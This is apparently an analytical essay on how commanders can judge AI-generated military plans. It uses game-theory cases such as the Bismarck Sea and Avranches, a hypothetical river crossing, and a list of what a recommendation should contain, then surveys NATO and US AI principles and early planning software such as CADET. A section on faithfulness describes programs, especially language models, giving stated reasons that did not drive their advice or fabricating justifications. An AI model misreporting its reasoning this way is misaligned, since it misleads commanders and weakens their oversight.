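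If the intelligence officer puts the chance of the reserve going north at 60 percent, attacking north scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50 and attacking south scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, so attacking south is optimal. If the officer says 40 percent, attacking north scores 0.60 and attacking south scores 0.52, so attacking north is optimal. The timetable for either attack would be labeled optimal.

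### The argument

The case against choosing a plan only because it is optimal has five premises:

1. A plan is optimal only for the objective, simulator, enemy model and starting situation that produced it.
2. The commander has several criteria, and nobody has put all of them into numbers.
3. The commander may modify the plan or merge it with another.
4. Subordinates have to act when the plan fails.
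5. Someone has to accept the risk.

Each premise describes something the commander must do that an optimal plan alone doesn't help with, such as checking the inputs against the real situation or telling subordinates what the plan is for. If the premises hold, calling a plan optimal is not enough to justify choosing it, although it may still be the best one available.

### How much the inputs matter

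An optimum depends on its inputs by definition, but how often this matters in practice is open to dispute. In the river example, small changes are enough to matter. If the division needed the crossing by 0530, plan B would miss the deadline even when it went well, because it opens the ford at 0550. If the midnight patrol found deeper water and the southern figures fell to 0.2 and 0.1, attacking north would be better wherever the reserve went. And if the simulator cannot simulate a bridge being blown up, the program will never count that danger against plan A.

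Some plans are best under a wide range of inputs. The clearest case is dominance. In *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, Cantwell (2003) explains to Army planners that if one course of action does better than another against everything the enemy can do, the staff can discard the worse one without judging which enemy action is more likely. Dominance is a reason to choose a plan, but a commander who receives only the timetable doesn't know that the plan has this advantage.

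Game theory offers another way to avoid guessing what the enemy will do. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) explains that the founders of game theory wanted to avoid assuming probabilities for the opponent's moves, so they derived them from the structure of the contest, in which each side knows that the other is also trying to win.

### Haywood's two battles

Oliver Haywood, an American colonel, connected game theory with the way commanders already made decisions. He began the work as a student at the Air War College in 1950, when Army doctrine had a five-step method that Cantwell considers almost the same as the later seven-step one. Doctrine told commanders to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy could do, whatever the enemy seemed to intend. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) describes this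 doctrine as conservative and analyzes two Second World War decisions to show how it relates to game theory.

One was the search for a Japanese convoy in the Bismarck Sea in March 1943. According to Bainbridge's classroom exercise *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (2016), radio intercepts had told the Americans where the convoy would start, where it was going and when, but they did not know whether it would pass north or south of the island of New Britain. Either route took three days. Rain was likely in the north and clear weather in the south. General George Kenney, who commanded the American air forces there, had to decide where to concentrate his search. Koudela's *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, a Hungarian study of Haywood's influence, reproduces the expected number of days of bombing.

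| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 days | 2 days |
| Search south | 1 day | 3 days |

A northern search guaranteed two days, while a southern one guaranteed only one. Kenney therefore searched north, as doctrine required. Game theorists call this the maximin choice because it has the best worst case. The Japanese wanted as few days as possible and faced at most two in the north and three in the south, so they sailed north. Neither side could have done better by changing its choice alone, and learning the other's intention would not have helped. In such cases, each side has one best plan, and doctrine and game theory both lead to it.

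The battle was nevertheless a disaster for the Japanese. According to Koudela, a similar convoy had got through two months earlier, and the Japanese did not know that the Americans would use a new bombing technique. The table counts days of bombing but not the ships lost on each day. North was still the better of the two routes, but if the Japanese had known how much damage each day of bombing would do, they might have preferred an option outside the table, such as keeping the convoy in port.

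Haywood's other case is set in August 1944, after American forces had advanced through a narrow gap at Avranches in Normandy. General Bradley could bring troops back to reinforce the gap, send them east against the Germans' line of retreat, or hold them in place for a day. The German commander, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap or withdraw. The table below, which follows Koudela's version, ranks the six outcomes for the Americans from 6 (best) to 1 (worst).

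| | Germans attack the gap | Germans withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the gap | The gap holds (2) | Weak pressure on the retreat (3) |
| Move east | The Germans cut the gap (1) | Strong pressure on the retreat (5) |
| Hold for a day | The gap holds and the Americans encircle the Germans (6) | Moderate pressure on the retreat (4) |

Holding was better than reinforcing whether the Germans attacked or withdrew, so Bradley could rule out reinforcing. Doctrine favored holding because its worst result was moderate pressure on a German retreat. But if the Germans expected Bradley to hold, they would do better to withdraw. If he expected them to withdraw, he would do better to move east, and if they expected that, they would do better to attack. Whatever the two sides chose, at least one would want to change its choice after learning the other's.

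Haywood wanted commanders to see what they risked when they departed from doctrine and bet on the enemy's intentions. If Bradley had bet on a withdrawal and moved east, he would have gained one place in the ranking by being right and lost five by being wrong.

The history behind this example turned out to be false. American accounts credited Bradley's foresight, but O'Neill reports that documents released later showed the Allies had intercepted Hitler's order to attack. Warfare History Network, a popular history site, says the decoded messages also included von Kluge's objections. Knowing this, Bradley could ignore the right-hand column, and holding became the best choice outright. Avranches is therefore poor evidence that commanders used such reasoning, though it shows how much one piece of intelligence can change the problem.

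### A random choice at the river

The river example has the same structure as Avranches. Attacking south has the better worst case, 0.4 against 0.3 for the north, but if the enemy expects that attack, it will send the reserve south. The brigade would then do better in the north, unless the enemy anticipated that too and sent the reserve there. The game-theoretic solution is a mixed strategy, in which the brigade chooses at random with calculated odds.

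Suppose the enemy has to place its reserve before it can see the attack, and let *p* be the probability that the brigade attacks north. The chance of success is then:

- 0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p* if the reserve is in the north
- 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.4*p* if the reserve is in the south

As *p* increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at *p* = 0.375. The brigade should attack north 37.5 percent of the time, which gives it a 0.55 chance of success wherever the reserve is. The enemy can hold the brigade to 0.55 by sending the reserve north half the time, so no other strategy guarantees more.

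The optimal plan also depends on the assumption about timing. In the wargame of plan A, the reserve set off only after the column had come under fire. If the enemy can always wait and respond in time, the chance of success is 0.3 in the north and 0.4 in the south, and randomizing is worse than attacking south. The same table of probabilities therefore has at least four optimal answers.

| Model of the enemy | Optimal choice | Chance of success |
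|---|---|---|
| Goes north with probability 0.6 | Attack south | 0.58 |
| Goes north with probability 0.4 | Attack north | 0.60 |
| Tries to outguess the brigade, without seeing its move | Attack north 37.5 percent of the time | 0.55 |
| Sees the attack and responds in time | Attack south | 0.40 |

### How to brief a random choice

Haywood found mixed strategies harder to apply than the rest of the theory but thought they might be useful, especially to small military organizations. O'Neill describes British soldiers in Malaya who used one without any theory. Insurgents could either storm their road convoys or snipe at them, and each kind of attack called for a different defensive formation. Every day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade picked a hand to decide the formation.

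The insurgents could have learned any pattern in the convoys' movements. The brigade will attack only once, but the enemy may still be able to predict its choice by studying the terrain or American doctrine, or by running a copy of the same program. The case for randomizing depends on the danger of being predicted, so it applies to a single battle too.

A staff officer could tell the commander, "Both plans are ready. If the enemy can work out which we prefer, our chance is 40 percent at best. If we draw lots, with three of eight slips marked north and five south, it is 55 percent wherever the reserve goes." The commander would approve the odds instead of a plan, and draw a slip by midnight, when plan A's company has to set out for the hill. Until then the battalions would have to prepare for both attacks, which takes time and might lower the chance of success of each.

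The commander might reasonably refuse. A commander who trusts the intelligence officer's 60 percent estimate can get 0.58 by attacking south, but would give up the protection the draw offers if the officer is wrong. More generally, Koudela writes that a strategy that accepts occasional losses for a better average made no sense in the Cold War, when a single loss could have been fatal.

If the slip says north and the attack fails because the reserve is there, the division commander will want to know why the brigade attacked the defended site. "We drew lots" would be a true and complete explanation, but the justification would be the table of probabilities and the argument that the enemy could have exploited a predictable choice.

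A program that makes the draw itself and prints one timetable leaves all of this out. Tonight it might print the northern attack, although it would print the southern one on five runs in eight. Both timetables come from the same optimal strategy, and the commander couldn't tell from either that the other was possible.

### Criteria without numbers

In principle, speed, losses and every other criterion can go into one objective, because decision theory shows that someone with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if maximizing a single score. But somebody has to find out what that score is. If the program's objective is 1 for a crossing by dawn and 0 otherwise, the program will choose a plan that loses fifty more vehicles to raise the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.56. Few commanders would make that trade, but even fewer could say in advance how many vehicles one percentage point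 is worth.

Ranking the outcomes is easier than scoring them and is sometimes enough. Ranks can show that one plan dominates another, or that Bradley's best choice keeps changing as each side responds to the other, but they can't be used to work out the odds for a mixed strategy. If the ranks at Avranches are treated as scores, Bradley should hold two-thirds of the time and otherwise move east. If losing the gap scores −10 instead of 1, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but he should hold about 88 percent of the time.

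Cantwell noted in 2003 that doctrine had no method for setting these values, which Haywood called military worth, and proposed a ten-step method. Analysts have found the task hard even with time and expert help. O'Neill describes a 1959 study of nuclear policy that polled strategists at RAND, a research institute, to estimate how the Soviet Union would value various outcomes of a war. The study never assigned a value to an American surrender. Lunde (2020), in *The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level*, argues that staffs can still learn from simple tables with rough values. He recommends them mainly for understanding what the enemy wants, which requires less precise values than choosing a plan does.

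So the second premise holds, but only in the modest sense that some of the commander's criteria have no numbers yet. A staff could supply more of those numbers over time. Until it does, the commander needs to know which criteria the score leaves out.

### Changing the plan and acting when it fails

A plan that was optimal may stop being optimal once the commander changes any part of it. A program may be able to score the new version in seconds, while a staff needs at least an hour to wargame it. This weakens the premise about modified plans, because a commander who wants the column to leave at 0200 can ask for the new score.

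The commander still couldn't tell from the score alone what to try next. A rise from 0.30 to 0.31 wouldn't show that the enemy reserve also sets off earlier, or that delaying it might help far more. Trying changes blindly could take hundreds of runs, and the commander would have to think of each change.

The developer has a similar answer to the premise about subordinates. A policy gives an action for every situation, including ones where things have gone wrong, so each battalion could carry a copy and follow it when the radios fail. For failures that the simulator includes, this could work better than relying on an officer's memory of the briefing. If wrecks block the embankment at 0415, the policy may send Second Battalion to the ford, just as the branch in plan A does.

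But if the simulator can't model a destroyed bridge, the policy has no entry for one. It might keep sending vehicles toward the bridge, or give an order for whichever situation looks most similar. The battalion commander would then have to improvise, and knowing the purpose of the attack would help more than knowing the timetable. A subordinate also can't tell from the policy's output whether the simulator covered the current situation. The premise therefore applies most strongly to surprises, which an enemy has good reason to cause.

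### Who accepts the risk

A brigade with a 0.55 chance of success fails 45 percent of the time. If the objective scores only success, all failures get the same score, whether the brigade ends the night intact on the near bank or leaves a battalion trapped at the bridge. The commander has to decide about each danger separately.

Formal responsibility doesn't require reasons. A commander could sign an order for an unexplained timetable and answer for the result, as people sometimes accept an operation because of the surgeon's record. But without an explanation, the commander couldn't tell the division which danger to prepare for. If the main risk is demolition, the division can bring bridging equipment forward, but if the main risk is rising water, that equipment may be needed at the ford. A single probability supports neither decision. The surgeon comparison raises a stronger objection to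 the whole argument, since a good enough record might make the other reasons unnecessary.

### Whether a record of success can replace reasons

People often rely on methods they don't understand because the results have been good. The brigade commander probably can't follow the calculations behind a rain forecast, but may reasonably use it to judge whether the ford will rise. Part of the justification is the forecasters' record, since they make thousands of forecasts and can check every one against the weather.

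A track record in planning river crossings would be much harder to build than one in forecasting the weather. Even if a program's first thirty plans all succeeded, that could be luck. If every crossing were equally difficult, a program that fails one time in ten would still succeed thirty times in a row about 4 percent of the time. Armies rarely attack across defended rivers, so a program would probably have fewer than thirty crossings on its record. An enemy, unlike the weather, can also study how the program plans and prepare for it.

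Simulated battles can supply numbers that real ones can't. O'Neill quotes the physicist P.M.S. Blackett, who argued in 1961 that game theory must be useless for war because investors and card players hadn't taken it up. Programs that draw on game theory have since beaten professional poker players, so that evidence no longer supports his argument. But Black and Darken (2024), who develop game-playing programs for military use at the Naval Postgraduate School, point out that such games have fixed rules and defined parameters, while real wargaming is less predictable. They regard winning games as only the first step toward showing that a program can give commanders useful insight. A poker or Go program trains on the game it will play, but the simulator at the river only approximates the battle, and thousands of simulated wins can't reveal a mistake built into the simulator.

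*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) makes the boldest case for relying on results. Hill holds a chair at the U.S. Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer at U.S. Army Cyber Command. They expect advanced AI to find better strategies than any human can, and argue that the more creative a strategy is, the harder a commander will find it to understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that human masters first took for a mistake and that later proved pivotal. An explanation may be impossible to check in the time available, or it may be reassuring but have little connection to the program's calculations. Commanders who insist on understanding a strategy before using it could then lose to an enemy who acts without that understanding.

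Hill and Blair propose to build trust by comparing several independently developed AI systems. The idea comes from artillery, where a mission proceeds only if separate calculations of the firing data agree. If the systems make similar recommendations, the commander can act; otherwise, people investigate.

This would catch many errors, but not errors in shared starting information. Two artillery crews who start from the same wrong target location will agree and both miss. Two programs that start from the same wrong depth for the ford will also agree and both be wrong. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data, which helps only if the programs also get their facts about tonight from different sources.

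Disagreement would also be hard to interpret. If two flawless programs each drew a plan from the optimal mixed strategy at the river, they would disagree about 47 percent of the time (2 × 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.47). An original plan might also come from only one of the systems. The others would fail to confirm it, so it would go for review to the people who, by Hill and Blair's own account, are least able to understand it. Those people would have to ask what each system had assumed, so they would still need the reasons behind each plan.

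Hill and Blair also cite General Ulysses S. Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines, and his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried it out. The plan worked. But Grant accepted the risk of a plan he had devised himself, and he knew what it depended on. Sherman was obeying a commander he knew and trusted. A commander who acts on an unexplained timetable bears the same responsibility as Grant but understands the plan no better than Sherman did. The campaign is also famous partly because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often reckless-looking plans turn out well.

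### What the commander needs short of an explanation

Hill and Blair are probably right that commanders won't be able to follow how a very capable program finds its plans. But a justification needs only claims that someone can check, such as that the reserve would take ninety minutes to drive to the ford.

Checking a plan is often much easier than finding one. The program may have searched millions of plans before choosing a night crossing at the ford, but the staff only has to pick the enemy moves it fears most and see how the plan would fare against each one. A surprising plan can pass this test. If the program recommends an attack that every officer considers foolish, it can show what happens when the enemy does what they expect, and they can look for the step they think is impossible. The staff can still miss a danger that nobody thinks to ask about.

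How much a commander can check also depends on the time available. When a decision must be made within seconds, as in missile defense, nobody can check anything after the warning arrives, so the commander has to examine the policy beforehand and decide when it may act. The brigade at the river has six hours to plan, which is enough to test a few claims but not to retrace a program's calculations.

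Some recommendations may fail even this modest test. The program may have an excellent record but base tonight's plan on patterns in the data that no officer can check before the attack. A commander might still be right to follow the plan, particularly if every plan the staff understands looks worse. But the commander would be relying on the record alone, and the division commander should hear that along with the other risks.

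## What a machine recommendation has to contain

A commander who can't follow how a program found its plan can still check claims about the plan itself. Validation tests and expert oversight, the usual grounds for trusting software, don't replace those claims. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that they help least with plans, because nobody can know beforehand whether a machine-made course of action will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was a good choice, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation.

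The steps of the planning process show which claims a commander needs. To fit into that process, a planning program has to supply seven items.

| Item | Planning step that calls for it | What it lets people do |
|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives | Course of action development | Make a choice |
| Results on each criterion, with ranges | Mission analysis, which sets the criteria, and course of action comparison | Weigh speed against losses |
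| An answer to "why not plan B?" | Course of action approval | Test the recommendation against a rival |
| Enemy responses considered | Course of action analysis | See which enemy moves nobody tried |
| Assumptions, and the point at which the advice changes | Mission analysis and course of action comparison | Know which reports matter during the night |
| Decision points and branches | Course of action analysis and orders production | Change plans in time |
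| A record of the model, the data and what was left out | Course of action analysis and the handover of the order | Check the work later |

### Real alternatives

Many planning programs produce only one plan. A developer can get several by using diverse planning, in which the program finds its best plan, then searches for the best plan that differs from it by at least a set amount, and so on. At the river, it might find plan A first and then plan B.

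The result depends on how the developer measures difference. If the program compares timetables line by line, delaying every unit in plan A by ten minutes changes every line. The program will then offer the delayed version as a new plan, although it would fail the screening test of distinguishability. It is better to compare the features that make plans different to a commander, such as the crossing site, the main effort and the use of the reserve.

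A search for difference alone can also produce throwaway courses of action. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum standard, for example by requiring an alternative's chance of success to be within ten percentage points of the best plan's. But the commander may well want to see a plan that falls just short of that standard if it would lead to far fewer deaths, and the rule might discard it.

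The alternatives also share the simulator's mistakes, such as a track to the ford that no longer exists.

### Results on each criterion, with ranges

A program searching for the best plan usually combines its measures of each plan into one score, but it can also keep the separate measures. Suppose the score is the percentage chance of success minus half a point for each vehicle lost. A score of 55 could mean a 62 percent chance of success with 14 vehicles lost, or a 75 percent chance with 40 lost. Many commanders would accept losing 14 vehicles but not 40.

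Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that plans often disappoint people because the program evaluates plans differently than they do. By default, their own planning model evaluates a plan by how long it takes. A program with that setting would not account for losses or surprise unless someone set it to.

Each result also needs a range. If the program simulates plan A 1,000 times, it can estimate the chance of success to within about three percentage points, and 10,000 runs would narrow that to about one. But this margin covers only chance variation between the simulated battles, and would be just as narrow if the simulator had the wrong depth for the ford. To show how uncertainty in its inputs affects the result, the program has to rerun the plan with low and high estimates of each input.

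Averages can also mislead. Suppose plan B loses 12 vehicles if the enemy reserve goes north and 40 if it goes south, while plan A loses 20 and 8. If the reserve is equally likely to go either way, plan B's average loss is 26 vehicles, which is far from what the brigade should expect in either case. The program should therefore report the northern and southern cases separately.

### Answering "why not plan B?"

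A commander who wants to cross a river at the ford will ask why the program recommends the bridge. Contrastive explanation is a technique for answering such questions. The program makes a second plan that must use the commander's alternative, then shows the two plans side by side.

Krarup and colleagues first studied what people ask about plans by showing 15 people videos of plans in three scenarios and collecting 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90 percent of all 168 were about why the plan contained one choice instead of another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included an action at all. The sample was small, but the pattern was strong.

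Their software turns such a question into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planning model and reruns the planner. It then checks the new plan against the original model and highlights the differences in actions and cost. In one example, two robots move pallets around a warehouse, and a user asks why one robot prepares a shelf so early. When the software delays that job by at least eight minutes, the robot gets in the other's way and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later.

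At the river, the commander could ask, "Why do we attack in the north rather than the south?" The program then rules out the northern road and plans again. It produces plan B, which opens the crossing forty minutes later than plan A. A plan made this way is sometimes better than the original, which is also useful to know because it means the planner missed something.

This technique can mislead. If the commander only requires a battalion to visit the ford, the program could send one there and straight back. That plan would satisfy the constraint, but the commander would learn nothing from it about a southern attack. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the imposed action serves the goal, so the user may have to add constraints until the alternative is a serious one.

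If the planner finds no plan that satisfies the constraint, one may still exist, because the planner may have run out of time or memory. When a problem includes quantities such as fuel, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. It is therefore more accurate to report that the planner found no southern plan in ten minutes than to report that there is no southern plan.

Finally, the questioner can only impose things that the model contains, which may not include the demolition of the bridge.

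### Enemy responses considered

To wargame the plans, the program plays each one against a list of enemy moves and reports the list with the results. It can also search for the enemy response that does each plan the most harm. This search guards against the passive enemy player who weakens many staff wargames.

However, the search covers only moves that the developers built in, so even a long list may omit the one that matters. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions that no decision support system can answer with certainty.

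The recommendation should also state which uncertain events the enemy controls. A program might give the bridge an 80 percent chance of standing in the same way as it gives a chance of rain, but the enemy commander chooses whether and when to blow it up. Blowing it up after 0415 would hurt the brigade most, because the two battalions waiting at the crossroads could then no longer open the ford by dawn.

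### The assumption behind plan A

A program can present an assumption, such as the bridge still standing, in a form a commander can use. Suppose it estimates that plan A has a 0.70 probability of success if the bridge is standing when the brigade arrives, and 0.30 if the bridge is down, because two battalions might still get across the ford. Plan B doesn't use the bridge, so its probability of success is 0.55 either way. These figures are newly invented and average over where the enemy reserve goes.

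Let *p* be the probability that the bridge will be standing. Plan A's chance of success is then

0.70*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.30 + 0.40*p*

Plan A is better than plan B if 0.30 + 0.40*p* is greater than 0.55, so *p* must be greater than 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625. The recommendation depends on the bridge being more than 62.5 percent likely to stand.

The brigade's engineer officer puts the probability at 80 percent, which gives plan A a 0.62 chance of success. But the officer considers anything from 55 to 90 percent plausible. At 90 percent, plan A's chance rises to 0.66, and at 55 percent it falls to 0.52, so plan B would be better. The commander can now question the engineer about the bridge without knowing how the program searches for plans.

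A program can find such a tipping point for any input by adjusting it in small steps until the recommendation changes. The result can look more precise than it is. If plan B's chance of success were 0.60, the tipping point for the bridge would be 75 percent, but at 0.50 it would be 50 percent.

Changing one input at a time can also hide a problem. Suppose plan B's 0.55 is the average of 0.70 with the reserve in the north and 0.40 with it in the south, at even odds. If the intelligence officer thinks the reserve is 60 percent likely to go north, plan B rises to 0.58 and the tipping point to 70 percent. Plan A's figures would probably fall, since the reserve would be at the bridge more often, and plan A could lose its lead even if the engineer is right about the bridge.

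The program can test an assumption only if someone has marked it as one. If the code fixes vehicle speed at ten kilometers an hour, mud on the road will never appear in the list.

### From the assumption to a decision point

The choice depends on the bridge, so the brigade should send scouts to check it for explosive charges and firing cables. Knowing that the bridge is standing is not enough, because the enemy could destroy it later. If the scouts walk as fast as the company that is to take the hill, they need almost four hours to cover the ten kilometers, so they should leave by 2000 to arrive before midnight.

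The deadline for their report comes from plan B, under which the brigade crosses the ford at 0300. The engineers need perhaps ten minutes to receive the order, an hour to drive to the ford and an hour to lay matting on the banks. The commander must therefore choose between the plans by 0050. Plan A's company will have left for the hill at midnight, but it can still turn back.

Suppose that over 100 such nights, the enemy destroys the bridge on 20 and the bridge stands on the other 80. The scouts find charges on 15 of the 20 nights. They also find charges on 8 of the 80 nights, but the enemy never sets them off.

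- The scouts find charges on 23 nights. The bridge stands on 8 of them, or 35 percent, so the brigade should choose plan B.
- The scouts search the bridge and find nothing on 77 nights. The bridge stands on 72 of them, or 94 percent, so the brigade should choose plan A.

A brigade that follows this rule succeeds about 65 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent if it always carries out plan A. The gain is modest because the scouts miss some charges and plan B often fails too.

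The decision point would read: "At 0050, if the scouts have found charges on the bridge and the ford is still shallow enough, the brigade carries out plan B." If the enemy destroys the bridge later, the brigade can still take the branch from the wargame until about 0415.

A program can find decision points by working out the best way to continue after each possible report and the latest time at which each option is still feasible. The calculation is misleading if the simulated commander learns everything at once, because real scouts may get lost or lose their radio. The recommendation should state what to do if no report has arrived by 0050, since silence doesn't mean that the bridge is free of charges. If the silence isn't evidence either way, the estimate stays at 80 percent and plan A still ranks first, but with much less confidence than after a search that found no charges.

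### The record

The record identifies the simulator and its version, and lists the maps, reports and estimates that went into it, with the time of each. A program can log all this automatically. If the midnight patrol finds deeper water, an officer can look up which simulations used last night's measurement and run them again.

The log can't include factors the developers never thought of, so people have to add a written statement of them, such as "The simulator does not model civilians on the road or enemy aircraft." The statement should also describe the kind of fighting the data came from. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, that combat data is scarce, and that enemy deception can skew it. A simulator built from desert battles may be a poor guide to fighting on an embankment across wet ground, even if its log is complete.

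### The bare plan beside the finished recommendation

Both versions below come with the same timetable, the one that plan A had after the wargame.

| | Bare optimal plan | Finished recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | None | Plan B at the ford; plan C at both sites, which is worse than A on every criterion |
| Results | Score: 0.62 | Chance of success: A 0.62 (0.52 to 0.66, depending on the bridge), B 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70, depending on the reserve). Vehicles lost: A 20 and B 12 if the reserve goes north, A 8 and B 40 if it goes south |
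| Why not plan B? | No answer | B is seven points less likely to succeed and opens the crossing forty minutes later. It saves vehicles only if the reserve goes north |
| Enemy responses | None listed | Reserve north, reserve south, shelling of the embankment, demolition. Not tried: air attack |
| Assumptions | None listed | The bridge is 80 percent likely to stand; below 62.5 percent, choose B. The ford stays shallow |
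| Decision points and branches | None | 0050: switch to B if scouts find charges and the ford is shallow enough. 0415: last chance to send two battalions to the ford |
| Record | None | Simulator version, drone film from 1100, last night's ford measurement, engineer's estimate. Left out: civilians, enemy aircraft |

The finished version still fits on a page. It doesn't prove that plan A is right, and a commander who distrusts the engineer's 80 percent estimate could reasonably choose plan B from the same table.

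### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A stated reason is faithful if the calculation that produced the recommendation used it. Suppose the program reports that it recommends plan A because the bridge will probably stand, but it learned from simulated battles in which attacks along good roads usually won, and it would recommend plan A whatever happened to the bridge. The stated reason might still be a sound justification for plan A. But it would mislead the commander, who would send scouts to the bridge and wrongly expect the advice to change if they found demolition charges there.

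Faithfulness matters more for some claims than for others. An officer can check on a map whether the reserve needs ninety minutes to reach the ford, and the answer is the same whether or not the program used that fact. But "the program tried the demolition of the bridge" and "the advice changes at 62.5 percent" are claims about the program's calculation. They are false if they misdescribe that calculation, and an officer cannot check them on a map.

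The staff can test a reason by changing the input it cites and running the program again. If they lower the bridge's chance of standing to 50 percent, plan A drops to 0.50 and the program should switch to plan B. If it still recommends plan A, the stated reason was not the deciding one. The staff can also change something that should make no difference, such as the numbers that identify the battalions. If the recommendation changes, the program is using something it hasn't reported. Both tests cover only the inputs that the staff think to change.

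Contrastive explanations have an advantage here because the same planner and model produce both plans, so the difference between the plans results from that model. Krarup and colleagues point out that their explanations can't answer questions about the planner's search process. The explanations also don't show that the model accurately represents the river.

The risk is greater when a language model writes the reasons. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, produce wrong information in confident language and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. If a separate planner did the calculation, the developer can have the software insert every figure from the stored results, and an officer can compare the text with the log. If the language model also chose the plan, there may be no log, and the staff would have to check the reasons mainly by rerunning the model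 with changed inputs.

### What NATO and the United States require

Official principles require much less than the seven items. NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or its members to have ways to verify, assess and validate them. The word "appropriately" leaves open who has to understand what. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO kept all six principles and called for standards, assessment templates and testing to put them into practice. The review board that NATO (2022) established also helps with this.

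The nearest American principle is "Traceable", one of five in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (February 2020). It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures". Those personnel could be engineers and testers, and need not include the commander.

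Both principles apply to a system as a whole rather than to each recommendation. A developer could arguably comply with both by documenting a program thoroughly and training its operators, even if the program printed only an optimal plan. The principles support the record most directly, and neither mentions alternatives, enemy responses or branches.

The American principle still appears to be in force in late 2026, but the department now puts more weight on speed. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for decision support, including campaign planning. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and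 he gave a board authority to waive requirements that are not in statute.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the strategy omits the ethics principles. Hegseth didn't revoke them, but he ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described the department's approach to responsible AI as implementing the 2020 principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* doesn't treat the January strategy as a repeal of them.

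The Pentagon's implementation of responsible AI has been patchy. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts on responsible AI were incomplete in April, and only three of the ten authorized posts in the responsible division were filled in February. GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and four reported requirements that weren't aligned with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, the director of the GAO review, describes those tenets as a memo, not a department instruction. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some of the ten were still at an early stage.

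Outsiders may also find it harder to follow what happens to the principles. In November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department's AI organization had become the Super Intelligence Office, and that experts wanted it to publish more about its work, as its predecessor had.

Some newer American rules are more specific but narrower. Since 8 September, teams that use AI to develop software for the department have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules would cover developers' use of AI to write a planning program, but not the plans that the program recommends.

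MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes contract guidance for language models that the department issued in October. The models must put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and officials may ask vendors for documentation. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules, which may be too slow for the brigade at the river, with its eighteen hours from order to dawn. Neither rule requires a program to report the point at which its advice changes, so an army that wants this would have to put it in the contract.

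## Early planning software tested against human staffs

The Pentagon paid for programs that took over parts of a staff's planning long before it adopted principles for AI. From the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, developers built CADET, which turned a rough plan into a detailed one; FOX-GA, which produced alternative plans; and Disciple-COA, which critiqued plans made by people. All three predated today's language models and relied on hand-built rules or search. Their developers already knew that officers would not accept a plan just because a computer had produced it.

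### From a sketch to 500 tasks

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, began in 1996 with money from a federal small-business program. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked. A planner entered the sketch and statement of a course of action as 2 to 20 broad tasks, together with the units, the usable routes and the expected enemy actions. A laptop of the time expanded this into as many as 500 detailed tasks in about 20 seconds.

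CADET started with the most urgent or most tightly constrained task and applied a rule that broke it into smaller tasks. For plan A, "seize the bridge" might become a road march, a smoke screen, an assault and a search for explosives. The program then assigned units, chose routes, set times, and estimated losses and supplies. After adding 10 to 20 tasks, it began another round. The developers interleaved these calculations because each affects the others. For example, a detour around an enemy unit delays a battalion, which may then find the enemy already in position.

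CADET used the same kind of rules to predict what the enemy would do, following the action, reaction and counteraction of a manual wargame. For example, if one brigade had to pass through another's positions to attack, a rule checked whether enemy artillery was within range and, if so, added an enemy artillery strike to the plan. That strike then triggered friendly tasks to locate the guns and fire back.

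CADET stopped the chain after three steps. Kott and colleagues found that going further added detail without making the plan more useful, because each extra step was less likely to happen. In the river example, the chain would end with the company taking the hill. The enemy's response, sending the reserve north early, would be the fourth step, so CADET would leave it out unless a planner entered it by hand.

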